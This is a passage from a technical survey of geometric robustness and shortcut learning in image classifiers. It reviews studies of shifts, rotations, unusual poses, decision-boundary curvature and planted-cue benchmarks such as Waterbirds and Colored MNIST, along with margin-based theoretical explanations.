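Because ManiFool follows gradients, it can miss the nearest failure. On 1,000 handwritten digits, the shifts it found that fooled the classifier had an average distance of 1.68, 9% farther than the 1.54 found by a slower exhaustive search. With rotation and scaling included, the gap shrank to 1%, and ManiFool was about nine times as fast. Kanbak and colleagues used only ManiFool on ImageNet, where the results of Engstrom and colleagues give reason to distrust gradient searches.

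Within each family of ImageNet networks, deeper networks needed larger transformations before they failed. One extra training pass through CIFAR-10 images that ManiFool had altered raised a network's average distance to failure from 1.13 to 1.78. The distance was 1.55 after a pass through images with random transformations of similar size, and 1.10 after a pass through unaltered images. ManiFool both made the training images and measured the distance, which could overstate the gain, but the network trained on those images also made fewer errors on random transformations.

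*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes GeoRobust, a later tool that searches for damaging movements without using gradients. It divides the range of movements into boxes, tests the centre of each, and subdivides the boxes most likely to contain a more damaging movement. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers on combinations of turns up to 20 degrees, shifts up to 22 pixels and 10% changes of scale. Accuracy fell from 74% to 28% for Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and from 86% to 66% for the most robust model, a large vision transformer called BEiT.

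They conclude that models with more parameters are more robust, but the relation looks loose in their own figures. A transformer with 88 million parameters fell to 35%, while a ResNet-50 with 26 million fell only to 54%. The models were downloaded and differ in more than size, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference.

### One-pixel shifts

Downsampling can make convolutional networks sensitive to small shifts of the image. The filters themselves handle shifts well, because the network applies the same ones everywhere. If the image moves by one pixel, each filter's pattern of responses moves with it. But downsampling shrinks the pattern by keeping only every second value, so a shift can change which responses it keeps. Suppose a filter's responses along one row are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Keeping the first, third and fifth gives 0, 0, 0. After a one-pixel shift the row is 1, 0,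 1, 0, 1, 0, and the same rule gives 1, 1, 1.

Samples taken at a given spacing can represent only patterns that vary slowly enough, according to the sampling theorem from signal processing. Engineers can blur the responses before downsampling, or redesign the layers so that the output provably stays the same.

Those proofs cover cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave at one edge reappear at the other. When a camera turns slightly, new pixels enter instead. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by taking overlapping crops from each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with the object inside every crop. For each photograph, they checked whether any permitted shift changed the predicted label. They also checked whether a shift changed the nearest neighbour, the picture with the most similar features among 1,300 others of the same class.

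The table gives the share of photographs for which at least one shift changed the result. AFC is a convolutional network proven to be robust to cyclic shifts.

| | Label changes, shifts up to 1 pixel | Label changes, shifts up to 9 pixels | Nearest neighbour changes, up to 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 30.2% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 14.6% | 34.8% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 6.6% | 15.8% | 37.6% |
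| AFC | 2.7% | 12.3% | 10.2% |

Shifman and Weiss put most weight on the last column, which gives their headline figure of about 40% for the best models. This test is strict because all the candidates belong to one class. When several are almost equally close, a tiny change in the features can reorder them, though the label changes much less often.

AFC's protection is incomplete because its proof assumes that the shifted image contains exactly the same pixels, which is false when a new column appears at the edge. More data does not reliably help either. OpenCLIP was trained on 2 billion captioned images, yet its label changed about as often as ResNet-50's. A large ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet changed its label on 5.7% of the photographs, slightly fewer than DINOv2. Transformers have their own sampling problem because they cut the image into fixed patches. As an image slid sideways,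 DINOv2's confidence in the correct label rose and fell at regular intervals, which Shifman and Weiss attribute to the patches.

Their remedy leaves the loss and the trained weights alone. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the test image, and the network sees only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, that crop is usually still in the picture, so the network receives the same pixels as before. The method fails only if the best crop lies near the edge. For an image *n* pixels wide, crops *k* pixels wide and shifts of up to *d* pixels, the chance that every shift leads to the same crop is at least

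((*n* − *k* + 1 − 2*d*) ÷ (*n* − *k* + 1 + 2*d*))²

if the rule is equally likely to pick any position. With *n* = 256, *k* = 150 and *d* = 1, this is (105 ÷ 109)², or about 93%. In practice the label often survives even when the crop changes. One version of the method cut DINOv2's label changes from 6.6% to 1.3%, and its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

### Unusual poses

Shifting or turning a photograph never shows the far side of the object, so Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles, against a plain background. Inception-v3 recognised 83% of the renders in ordinary views, so their artificial look was not a serious obstacle. When the researchers chose the angle, position and distance at random, the model recognised the median object only 3.09% of the time.

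That figure reflects the difficulty of small objects as well as unusual viewpoints. In many of the random poses the object is far away and therefore small, and the network's correct answers were concentrated among the nearer poses.

Alcorn and colleagues also started from random poses that the network got right and changed one angle at a time, trying 100 random values. The median smallest change that caused an error was about 10 degrees for turning the object left or right, 8 degrees for tipping it forwards or backwards, and 9 degrees for rolling it sideways. Many of the starting poses probably lay close to the limit of what the network could recognise, so these figures do not mean that a bus in a normal side view becomes unrecognisable after 8 degrees.

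AlexNet, an older network, also misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 confidently misclassified. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it sounds, because AlexNet misclassified 99.7% of random poses.

After further training that included unusual poses of the 30 objects, AlexNet's error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only to 89.2%. Little of what the network learned about how the 30 objects look from different sides carried over to others of the same kind. Thirty objects is a small training set, and the researchers acknowledge that using many more might help.

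Recent benchmarks mostly test whether vision-language models can reason about viewpoints, which is a different skill from naming an object. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model has to move through a scene until it reaches a target viewpoint. The best model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, succeeded in 12% of the tasks, while people succeeded in 93% of a subset of 100 tasks. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests how well models combine several views. Every model scored below 34% when given a single view, but the newer ones gained 25.5 percentage points on average when given six. A model could do badly on both benchmarks and still recognise an overturned bus, so these results don't show whether the weakness that Alcorn and colleagues found persists.

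### Measuring the distance to the boundary

The other sense of geometric brittleness concerns the input margin, an image's distance to the decision boundary. The formula given earlier, which divides the gap between the scores by its steepness, is exact for a two-class model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The steepness is then the length of the weight vector:

input margin = size of the score ÷ length of the weight vector

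Suppose a linear model has weights 3 and 4, and an image has two pixels with values 2 and 1. The score is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The weight vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the decision boundary, where the score is zero, is 10 / 5 = 2 units away. The shortest path to it lowers the first pixel by 1.2 and the second by 1.6. Doubling both weights raises the score to 20 and the length to 10, so the boundary is still 2 units away. If the image is correctly classified, the output margin doubles and cross-entropy falls from about 0.000045 to 0.000000002.

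In a deep network, the steepness of the score varies from place to place, so researchers have to search for the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for it by minimising the sum of two terms. One is the inverse of the cross-entropy, which shrinks as the image leaves its class. The other is the length of the change to the image multiplied by a penalty, which keeps the change small.

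The distance that such a search finds is only an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, so a weak search makes a network look more robust than it is. This happened in tests with moved images, where accuracy on ImageNet was 63% under gradient search and 31% under grid search. Comparisons between losses are especially prone to this error because a new loss may make the gradients that the search follows less informative. The measured distance then grows even though the boundary has not moved.

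### The shape of the boundary

Boundary curvature measures how sharply the boundary bends at a point. In any one direction, the magnitude of the curvature is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the bend. A flat boundary, such as that of the linear model above, therefore has zero curvature. The sign shows whether the boundary bends towards the image or away from it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a boundary can be flat in some directions and sharply bent in others.

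*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two small convolutional networks, at the nearest boundary points found for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. Many of the curved directions were shared across images, and the networks were vulnerable along them. The researchers collected 200 of these shared directions for each network. In one network, the part of an adversarial change that lay along them had 64% of the change's full length, compared with 25% for random noise. That network tolerated noise in the remaining directions much better.

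Paiton and colleagues (November 2026) investigated how many directions lead quickly to the boundary. They found the nearest boundary point, then repeated the search for about 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. They also sampled random directions in between. Across 100 correctly classified images, mostly with CIFAR-10 networks, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions. Nearby errors therefore seem to fill large continuous regions, which counts against older suggestions that they are isolated points or the result of thin spikes in the boundary.

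This evidence is incomplete because the distances include only boundary points that are valid images, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. For the standard network, at least 40% of the sampled directions had such a point, and the boundary may be farther away in the rest.

Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images and flattened it, and it made more difference than the choice between the two ResNet architectures. For eight of the ten classes, it also spread the nearby errors more evenly over the other labels. Paiton and colleagues take this to mean that closeness to the boundary had become a poorer guide to similarity in meaning.

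### Paths through a video

Videos contain small natural movements, so nobody has to design them. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured how straight a path a network's features follow from frame to frame. They subtracted each frame's features from the next frame's, measured the angle between successive differences, and averaged the angles over the video. An average of zero means a straight path. They also call this angle "curvature", but it describes the path of the features, not the decision boundary.

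When a single white pixel moves one place per frame along a black row, each step turns one pixel off and its neighbour on, and the angle between successive steps, measured in pixel values, is 120 degrees. A feature that recorded the white pixel's position would give an angle of zero. Earlier experiments by Hénaff and colleagues suggested that human perception similarly straightens natural videos.

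Ordinary image classifiers instead made the path more curved than it was in the pixels. Most adversarially trained classifiers made it straighter, but networks that blur before downsampling and networks built to resist corruptions such as noise did not. All of these models date from 2022 or earlier.

An adversarially trained ResNet-50 also gave the right label a steadier probability across the frames of unfamiliar videos. Steadiness alone is of limited value, because a network that always gives the right label a low probability is steady too. Harrington and colleagues also tried including straightness in the loss of a network that predicts the next frame of a video. The added penalty could straighten the features but had little effect on the final output.

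### Whether failure on one test predicts failure on another

Engstrom and colleagues found little sign that networks trained to resist small pixel changes also tolerate movement better, as they should if the two senses of brittleness had a common cause. On handwritten digits, such a network was right 34% of the time under the worst shift, compared with 90% for the standard network. Under the worst rotation the two were almost equal, at 72% and 71%. On CIFAR-10, with shifts and rotations combined, the figures were 6% and 3%. When they moved the image and altered its pixels as well, the drops in accuracy roughly added up. GeoRobust gave a similar result for Inception-v3, which scored 31% with adversarial training and 28% without.

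Predictions can become steadier on videos without becoming more accurate under grid search, because the videos test typical behaviour over small natural movements, while grid search looks for the worst case over much larger ones. In ResNet-50, for example, training on randomly moved copies raised accuracy on randomly moved ImageNet pictures from 63% to 69% but hardly changed accuracy under grid search. A claim that some loss reduces geometric brittleness therefore means little unless we know which changes were tested and how the testers searched among them.

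A failed movement test also does not show why the network failed. A network may misclassify an overturned bus because it relies on the road usually beneath it, or because its training photographs never showed a bus from below. A different loss might discourage the first problem, which is a shortcut, but seems unlikely to fix the second, which is a gap in the data, if the photographs stay the same.

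## Experiments that plant a shortcut in the training images

Researchers can test whether a shortcut makes a network fail by creating the shortcut themselves. They add a cue to the training images, or select images that already contain one, and decide how often it agrees with the label. Then they test the network on images where the cue no longer agrees with the label. If two sets of networks differ only in how often the cue agreed with the label during training, that difference must have caused any consistent gap in their test results.

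*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) is a recent example. Its images show clothing from ten classes pasted onto small photographs of other things. In one version, a coloured square in the upper-left corner indicates the class. In others, the cue is the kind of background or a tint over the whole image. The cue agrees with the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the test images, the researchers assign the cue at random, so it agrees with the label 10% of the time. If a network trained with 95% agreement used only the square, it would score 95% on images like those it trained on and 10% on the test.

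Some experimenters make the planted cue point to a wrong class in every test image, so a network that follows it scores below chance. Others remove the cue, which also makes the test images look different from the training images. Scores from these tests are not directly comparable.

### Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA

Colored MNIST adds colour to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. In the version from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a network classifies each digit as below 5 or not. The researchers deliberately gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so a network that recognised every digit correctly would match only 75% of the labels. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in a second, and 10% in the test set. A network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training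 images and 17.1% on the test images. A network trained and tested on grey digits scored 73.0% on the test images.

In this dataset, colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. A rule that used only colour would get about 85% of them right, against 75% for the digit. Relying on colour is therefore a good way to fit the training images, and a loss meant to favour the digit needs further information, such as which training set each image came from.

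The name Colored MNIST also refers to a different dataset, which Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) use in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In this version, the digit always gives the correct label, while the colour disagrees with the label in 2.5% of the training images. The digit therefore predicts the label better than colour does, so a network that follows colour has made a mistake that the training images could have corrected.

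*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or forest. The network has to tell seabirds and waterfowl from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background.

For their other image task, Sagawa and colleagues planted nothing. CelebA is a large collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as hair colour. The network has to tell blond hair from dark, and the shortcut is whether the label records the person as a man or a woman. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group in both datasets:

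| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |
| CelebA | Dark-haired woman | 71,629 | 9,767 |
| | Dark-haired man | 66,874 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,480 |
| | Blond man | 1,387 | 180 |

In Waterbirds, each background is strong evidence for one of the classes. In CelebA, 98% of the men in the training set have dark hair, but so do 76% of the women. Gender therefore predicts hair colour reliably only for men, so no network could do well on CelebA by using gender alone.

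### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide a complete failure on a small group. Take an invented test of 2,000 photographs in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 931 | 98% |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,907 | 95.4% |

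The classifier's average accuracy is 95.4%, and its worst-group accuracy is 30%. A rule based only on the ground would have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A classifier that got 94% of every group right would have the lowest average of the three, although it is the only one that seems to recognise the animals.

The real figures are similar. Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs and continued training them on each task with the standard loss. On Waterbirds the average accuracy was 97.3% and the worst-group accuracy 60.0%. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. (The Waterbirds test set has equal numbers of each bird on the two backgrounds, so the researchers weighted its groups by their share of the training set when they computed the average.)

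Both networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training images in every group. The Waterbirds network had thus learned to classify the 56 waterbirds on land, but what it learned often failed on new ones. By then the training loss was close to zero, which left little error for further training to correct.

Worst-group accuracy is also noisy, because the worst group is often small. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men, so one photograph changes that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. A gap of a few points between two methods may therefore be due to chance.

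### Predictivity and availability

Networks trained on Waterbirds overuse the background even though the bird is a more reliable guide to the label, so reliability alone does not determine which cue a network learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

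To control the two separately, they generated artificial data from pairs of hidden numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the core feature (their term for the stable feature). Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred above zero for class +1 and the same distance below zero for class −1. The number's sign therefore indicates the class, and it is more reliable when the centres are farther from zero. A centre at 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and one at 1.04 gives 85%.

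The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers:

input = (*a*ₛ × shortcut value × *w*ₛ) + (*a*꜀ × core value × *w*꜀)

Here *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and *a*ₛ and *a*꜀ set the availability of the shortcut and core features. If *a*ₛ is 64 and *a*꜀ is 1, a shortcut value of 1.5 moves the input 96 units along its direction, while a core value of 1.5 moves it 1.5 units. The formula adds no noise, so both values can be recovered exactly, and a statistically optimal classifier would give the same answers at any scaling.

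The optimal classifier makes some use of the shortcut too, because the shortcut carries some information. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relies on it. They gave both classifiers 900 evenly spaced combinations of shortcut and core values and recorded how often each answer agreed with the sign of each feature. As long as a classifier agrees with both features at least half the time, their score works out as

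reliance = 2 × (agreement with the shortcut − agreement with the core feature)

shortcut bias = network's reliance − optimal classifier's reliance

Suppose the optimal classifier agrees with the shortcut on 60% of the combinations and with the core feature on 90%, which gives it a reliance of −0.6. A network that agrees with each on 75% has a reliance of 0 and therefore a shortcut bias of 0.6. A positive bias means that the network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, even if it does not use the shortcut more than the core feature.

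When both features predicted the class 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough relative to the other feature, networks could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. The researchers plotted the decision boundary of one network, which had a bias of 0.53.

The researchers then kept the data the same, with a shortcut that was 64 times as available as the core feature but only 85% predictive, and varied the network. Bias toward the shortcut rose with the number of layers. Networks without a nonlinear function between their layers had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer with a standard nonlinear function was enough to produce it. A mathematical approximation for very wide networks shows the same difference. In another test, both features had the same scale, but the researchers passed the core feature through several layers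 of a random network before adding it to the input. Networks relied more on the shortcut, which was easier to extract.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in images. They drew a circle and a square at random positions and set each shape's colour using a different hidden number. The circle was the shortcut, and they varied its availability by changing its area. When the two colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, was more biased towards the circle the larger it was. With a circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. This may partly explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of the image than the object does.

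They also tested this idea on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive, ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. It rose again when they enlarged the birds, blanked out parts of the background or turned the background grey, although the background still predicted the label just as well. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet was also sensitive to such changes when they trained only its last layer.

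Hermann and colleagues trained all these networks with squared error, which is the squared difference between the network's output and a target number. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss rises again if the output overshoots the target, so minimizing it does not keep enlarging the output margins. The networks still learned shortcuts, so cross-entropy's continual reward for larger margins cannot be the only cause, although it may still make the bias worse.

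A shortcut's availability and how often it agrees with the label are harder to separate outside artificial data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from networks' behaviour instead of setting it in advance, and found that availability rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often.

### When the cue becomes reliable

How often a cue agrees with the label can also change during training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cue's reliability early in training matters. In their first task, each image showed one of four shapes filled with one of four textures, and the label was the shape. A small convolutional network trained in the ordinary way, with textures that usually matched the shape, scored 89.4% when the two cues agreed and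 5.6% when they conflicted, while guessing would have scored 25%. When the cues conflicted, the network chose the class that matched the texture 87.9% of the time.

When the network trained first on shapes with random textures, its accuracy on conflicting images rose to 81.2%, and its accuracy on matching images fell only to 87.7%. A small vision transformer's accuracy on conflicting images rose from 3.8% to 64.3% when it trained first on a mixture of simplified images that emphasised shape. Training on degraded images in which texture still predicted the label worked less well, which suggests that how reliably texture predicted the label mattered more than how clearly it was visible.

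These large gains came from using different training images, without changing the loss. They don't show that a new loss could do the same with the original images.

The gains can also disappear quickly. In a later experiment, Park and colleagues blended textures into CIFAR-10 photographs and trained two convolutional networks from scratch in two stages. In the first stage, the texture matched the object at one of several rates. In the second, it predicted the label very reliably. The table gives the average accuracy on photographs whose texture was associated with the wrong class.

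| Texture matches object in first stage | Before second stage | After 1 pass through the second-stage images | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A single pass through images whose texture reliably predicted the class removed most of the benefit. So good early training doesn't protect a network if the shortcut becomes reliable later, as it might when a company adapts a general model to its own small dataset.

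Park and colleagues also tested seven fixed sets of image features, including those of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, by training only a simple classifier on top of them. Average accuracy on conflicting photographs was 56.9% when texture matched the object at the chance rate in training, 44.9% when it matched in 75% of the training images, and 11.4% when it always matched. Most of the drop came between 75% and 100%, as the training set lost its last images that contradicted the shortcut.

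### Architectures and learning rates

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels in every training image, in a position that always identified the image's class. They then tested three kinds of network with and without the patch. On four collections of small images, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, vision transformers lost the most accuracy without the patch, followed by fully connected networks and then convolutional networks. In a fully connected network, every pixel has its own weights. All three kinds did worse without the patch the longer they trained, and higher learning rates also increased their reliance on it. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in a follow-up titled *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, added a cue based on brightness and again found transformers the most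 susceptible.

This ranking of architectures does not hold in general. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds after pretraining on either the standard ImageNet or a version about ten times as large. With the larger version, the best transformer had a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, against 80.5% for the best convolutional network. With the standard version, the same transformer architecture scored 44.6%, while the convolutional networks scored between 60.3% and 64.9%. The choice of pretraining data changed the transformer's accuracy by much more than the gap between the architectures.

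The learning-rate result is also in dispute. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates instead made networks rely less on the shortcut, up to the point where training became unstable. They found this on several planted shortcuts, including their version of Colored MNIST, and on CelebA and Waterbirds.

One proposed explanation is based on cross-entropy. Networks tend to learn the simple cue first, so early in training they classify most images correctly but misclassify those that contradict the shortcut. High learning rates make the logits grow quickly, so the network assigns very high probability to its wrong answers. Suppose one image in 40 conflicts with the shortcut. If the output margin is −1 on that image and 1 on the other 39, the conflicting image contributes about 10% of the total loss. At margins of −6 and 6, it contributes about 98%, so training mostly corrects the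 error on that image. In the experiments, networks did better on test images where the shortcut did not correlate with the label if conflicting images had made up a larger share of the loss at some point in training. This correlation across training runs supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

If the explanation is right, it may also account for the disagreement. Suhail and Sethi's patch always agreed with the label, so their training sets had no conflicting images that could dominate the loss. The two studies also differ in their networks and training schedules. A direct test would vary the learning rate and the share of conflicting images together.

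It would also mean that cross-entropy does not always favour the shortcut. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so it can push the network away from a shortcut if some training images contradict that shortcut. If none do, the shortcut and the object predict the labels equally well, and a loss can favour the object only if it treats the two differently, for example by penalising the kind of feature that shortcuts tend to be.

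### From planted cues to natural photographs

Planting a shortcut gives good evidence about the causal effect of one known cue, but weaker evidence about photographs in general, because the experimenter has chosen a cue that is easy to learn, made it very reliable in training, and then made it unreliable in the test. Even established tests give conflicting results about which remedies work. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published results for 22 training methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings.

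Part of the reason is that the tests do not all measure shortcut learning. Bell and colleagues trained one network in the standard way and another with extra weight on the rare groups, then scored each test by comparing how well the two networks predicted the labels of the worst group. A score well above zero means that the shortcut accounts for much of the difficulty. CelebA scored 2.39 and Waterbirds 1.32, but NICO++ scored −0.47. The original photographs of ImageNet-9 scored −0.01, and a network with standard training did about equally well on all groups of these photographs. A copy of Waterbirds with city and country backgrounds also scored 1.32, so the Waterbirds result does not seem to depend on its particular lake and forest pictures.

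Natural shortcuts can also keep working when the images change. The frequency shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found in ImageNet models still helped on some shifted test sets. An experiment that reverses a planted cue in the test images would not show this.

These experiments cannot show how many natural shortcuts behave like a coloured digit or a pasted background. Estimating that number would require a representative sample of the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, which the searches described earlier do not provide.

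## Mathematical explanations of why training favours the shortcut

In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label. A network that used only the bird could bring the training loss as close to zero as any other network, and it would also work on new backgrounds. Yet standard training produces networks that rely on the background. Many settings of the weights fit the training images almost perfectly, so an explanation has to identify why gradient descent tends to find ones that use the shortcut. Some proposed causes are properties of cross-entropy, while others would remain under a different loss.

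One explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Puli and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Shah and colleagues that networks learn a linear rule rather than a nonlinear one during the first pass through the training data. They object that this describes only early training, so it does not explain why the network fails to learn the stable feature later. It also does not explain why a network would favour one of two equally simple features.

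### Why the largest margin can favour the shortcut

To study two equally simple features, Puli and colleagues invented a dataset in which each "image" is a list of numbers:

image = (*B* × shortcut, label, noise, noise, …)

The shortcut is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of the training images. The number *B*, which is greater than 1, makes the shortcut easier to use. The next entry is the label, so it is a perfect stable feature. The remaining entries are random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model's score is a weighted sum of all the entries.

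They trained this model with cross-entropy on 1,000 images of 300 entries each, with *B* set to 10. After 50,000 passes it classified every training image correctly, and its loss was about a billionth. They then tested it on a set where the shortcut agreed with the label in only 10% of images, and it classified fewer than 40% correctly. It got about 90% right when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% when it did not. The model had reached its very low training loss by using the shortcut for the majority group and memorising the noise in the minority group.

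Soudry and colleagues found that, as training on cross-entropy continues, a linear model approaches the boundary farthest from the nearest training images. Among all the weights that give every training image an output margin of at least 1, this max-margin solution has the smallest squared norm, the sum of the squared weights. These two descriptions of the solution are equivalent because a linear model's input margin is its output margin divided by the length of the weight vector. Training therefore favours whichever features can separate the images with the smallest weights.

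Suppose there are 1,000 images with 3,000 noise entries each, ten of the images belong to the minority group, and *B* is 10. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 on it to give every image a margin of 1, so its squared norm is 1.

Another model puts a weight of 0.19 on the shortcut. This adds 10 × 0.19 = 1.9 to the margin of each majority image and subtracts 1.9 from the margin of each minority image. To classify the ten minority images correctly, the model also uses the noise. Its noise weights are 0.0012 times the sum of the ten minority images' noise vectors, each multiplied by its image's label. Each minority image's own noise is part of this sum, and the squares of its 3,000 noise entries add up to about 3,000, so its margin rises by about 0.0012 × 3,000 = 3.6. The noise in any other image has no systematic relation to the sum and changes that image's margin only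 slightly, in either direction.

| Images | From the shortcut | From the noise (± typical variation) | Output margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 majority images in training | +1.9 | 0 ± 0.2 | about 1.9 |
| 10 minority images in training | −1.9 | 3.6 ± 0.2 | about 1.7 |
| New majority images | +1.9 | 0 ± 0.2 | about 1.9 |
| New minority images | −1.9 | 0 ± 0.2 | about −1.9 |

All the training images almost certainly have margins above 1. The squared norm is 0.19² ≈ 0.036 for the shortcut plus 0.0012² × 10 × 3,000 ≈ 0.043 for the noise, or about 0.08 in total. This is less than a tenth of the squared norm needed to use the stable feature alone. However, the model gets practically every new minority image wrong.

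A model could also combine the stable feature with noise, so a squared norm below 1 does not prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues derive a lower limit on the squared norm of all such combinations. In this illustration, any weights that separate the images and give the stable feature at least as much influence as the shortcut have a squared norm of at least about 0.14. Since 0.08 is smaller, the max-margin solution must rely more on the shortcut than on the stable feature.

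Their Theorem 1 generalises this comparison. Let *n* be the number of training images, *k* the number in the minority group, and *d* the number of entries per image. There are constants C₁ and C₂ such that the max-margin solution gives the shortcut more influence than the stable feature, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*), if *n* is large enough and

- *k* is less than *n*/10,
- *d* is at least C₁ × *k* × log(3*n*), and
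- *B* is greater than C₂ × √(*d*/*k*).

The proof constructs weights as in the illustration, which gives an upper limit on the norm that a shortcut solution needs. It then uses convex duality, a standard way to bound a minimum from below, to show that solutions favouring the stable feature need a larger norm. Many noise entries help the shortcut solution because the benefit to a memorised image grows in proportion to *d*, while the interference with other images grows only with the square root of *d*. A large *B* keeps the shortcut's weight small.

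Accuracy on new minority images is therefore at most 50%, because the shortcut outweighs the stable feature and pushes the score the wrong way, while the noise is as likely to help as to hurt. Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds, where the network had learned almost all its minority training images but often failed on new ones. If the minority group is small enough, the theorem can also hold without overparameterisation (having more weights than images), which earlier work had often blamed for shortcut learning.

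The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks, because the proof gives C₁ a value of more than five million. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the illustration above, which needs the direct calculation, or Puli and colleagues' own experiment with 300 entries. That experiment suggests that the effect occurs under much milder conditions than the proof requires. They also saw the effect in a small neural network, whose accuracy on the test images was still below 50% after 40,000 passes.

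Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, is a common remedy for memorisation. In a version of the linear experiment with 800 entries, a very small amount raised test accuracy to about 50%, but with larger amounts the model did worse than with none. This is expected from the theory, because weight decay penalises large weights and the stable feature needs a larger weight than the shortcut does.

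### Equal margins as a remedy

A model that uses only the stable feature gives every image the same margin, but one that uses the shortcut gives the majority and minority groups different margins unless the noise makes up the difference. Puli and colleagues prove (Theorem 2) that if *d* is less than *n* and every training image has exactly the same positive margin, then with probability 1 the model puts all its weight on the stable feature. In the proof, each image imposes one condition on the weights, and because there are more images than weights, random noise cannot satisfy all the conditions at once.

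This suggests a loss that is lowest at some chosen margin and rises beyond it. Cross-entropy has no such minimum, so the margins can keep growing at different rates. Puli and colleagues designed losses on this principle, and in the linear dataset, where images outnumber weights, all of them led the model to use the stable feature.

The condition that *d* is less than *n* matters, though. In the illustration, each image has 3,002 entries and there are only 1,000 images, so many settings of the weights give equal margins. If training starts from zero weights, minimises such a loss and converges to a common margin, it reaches the setting with the smallest norm. Scaled to a margin of 1, this setting has a squared norm of about 0.03. The shortcut supplies about 0.93 of each majority image's margin and the stable feature about 0.03, so the model still gets nearly every new minority image wrong.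 Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal-margin solutions are not unique when weights outnumber images, as they do in most deep networks. For those networks, the case for equal margins relies on experiments.

### Gradient starvation

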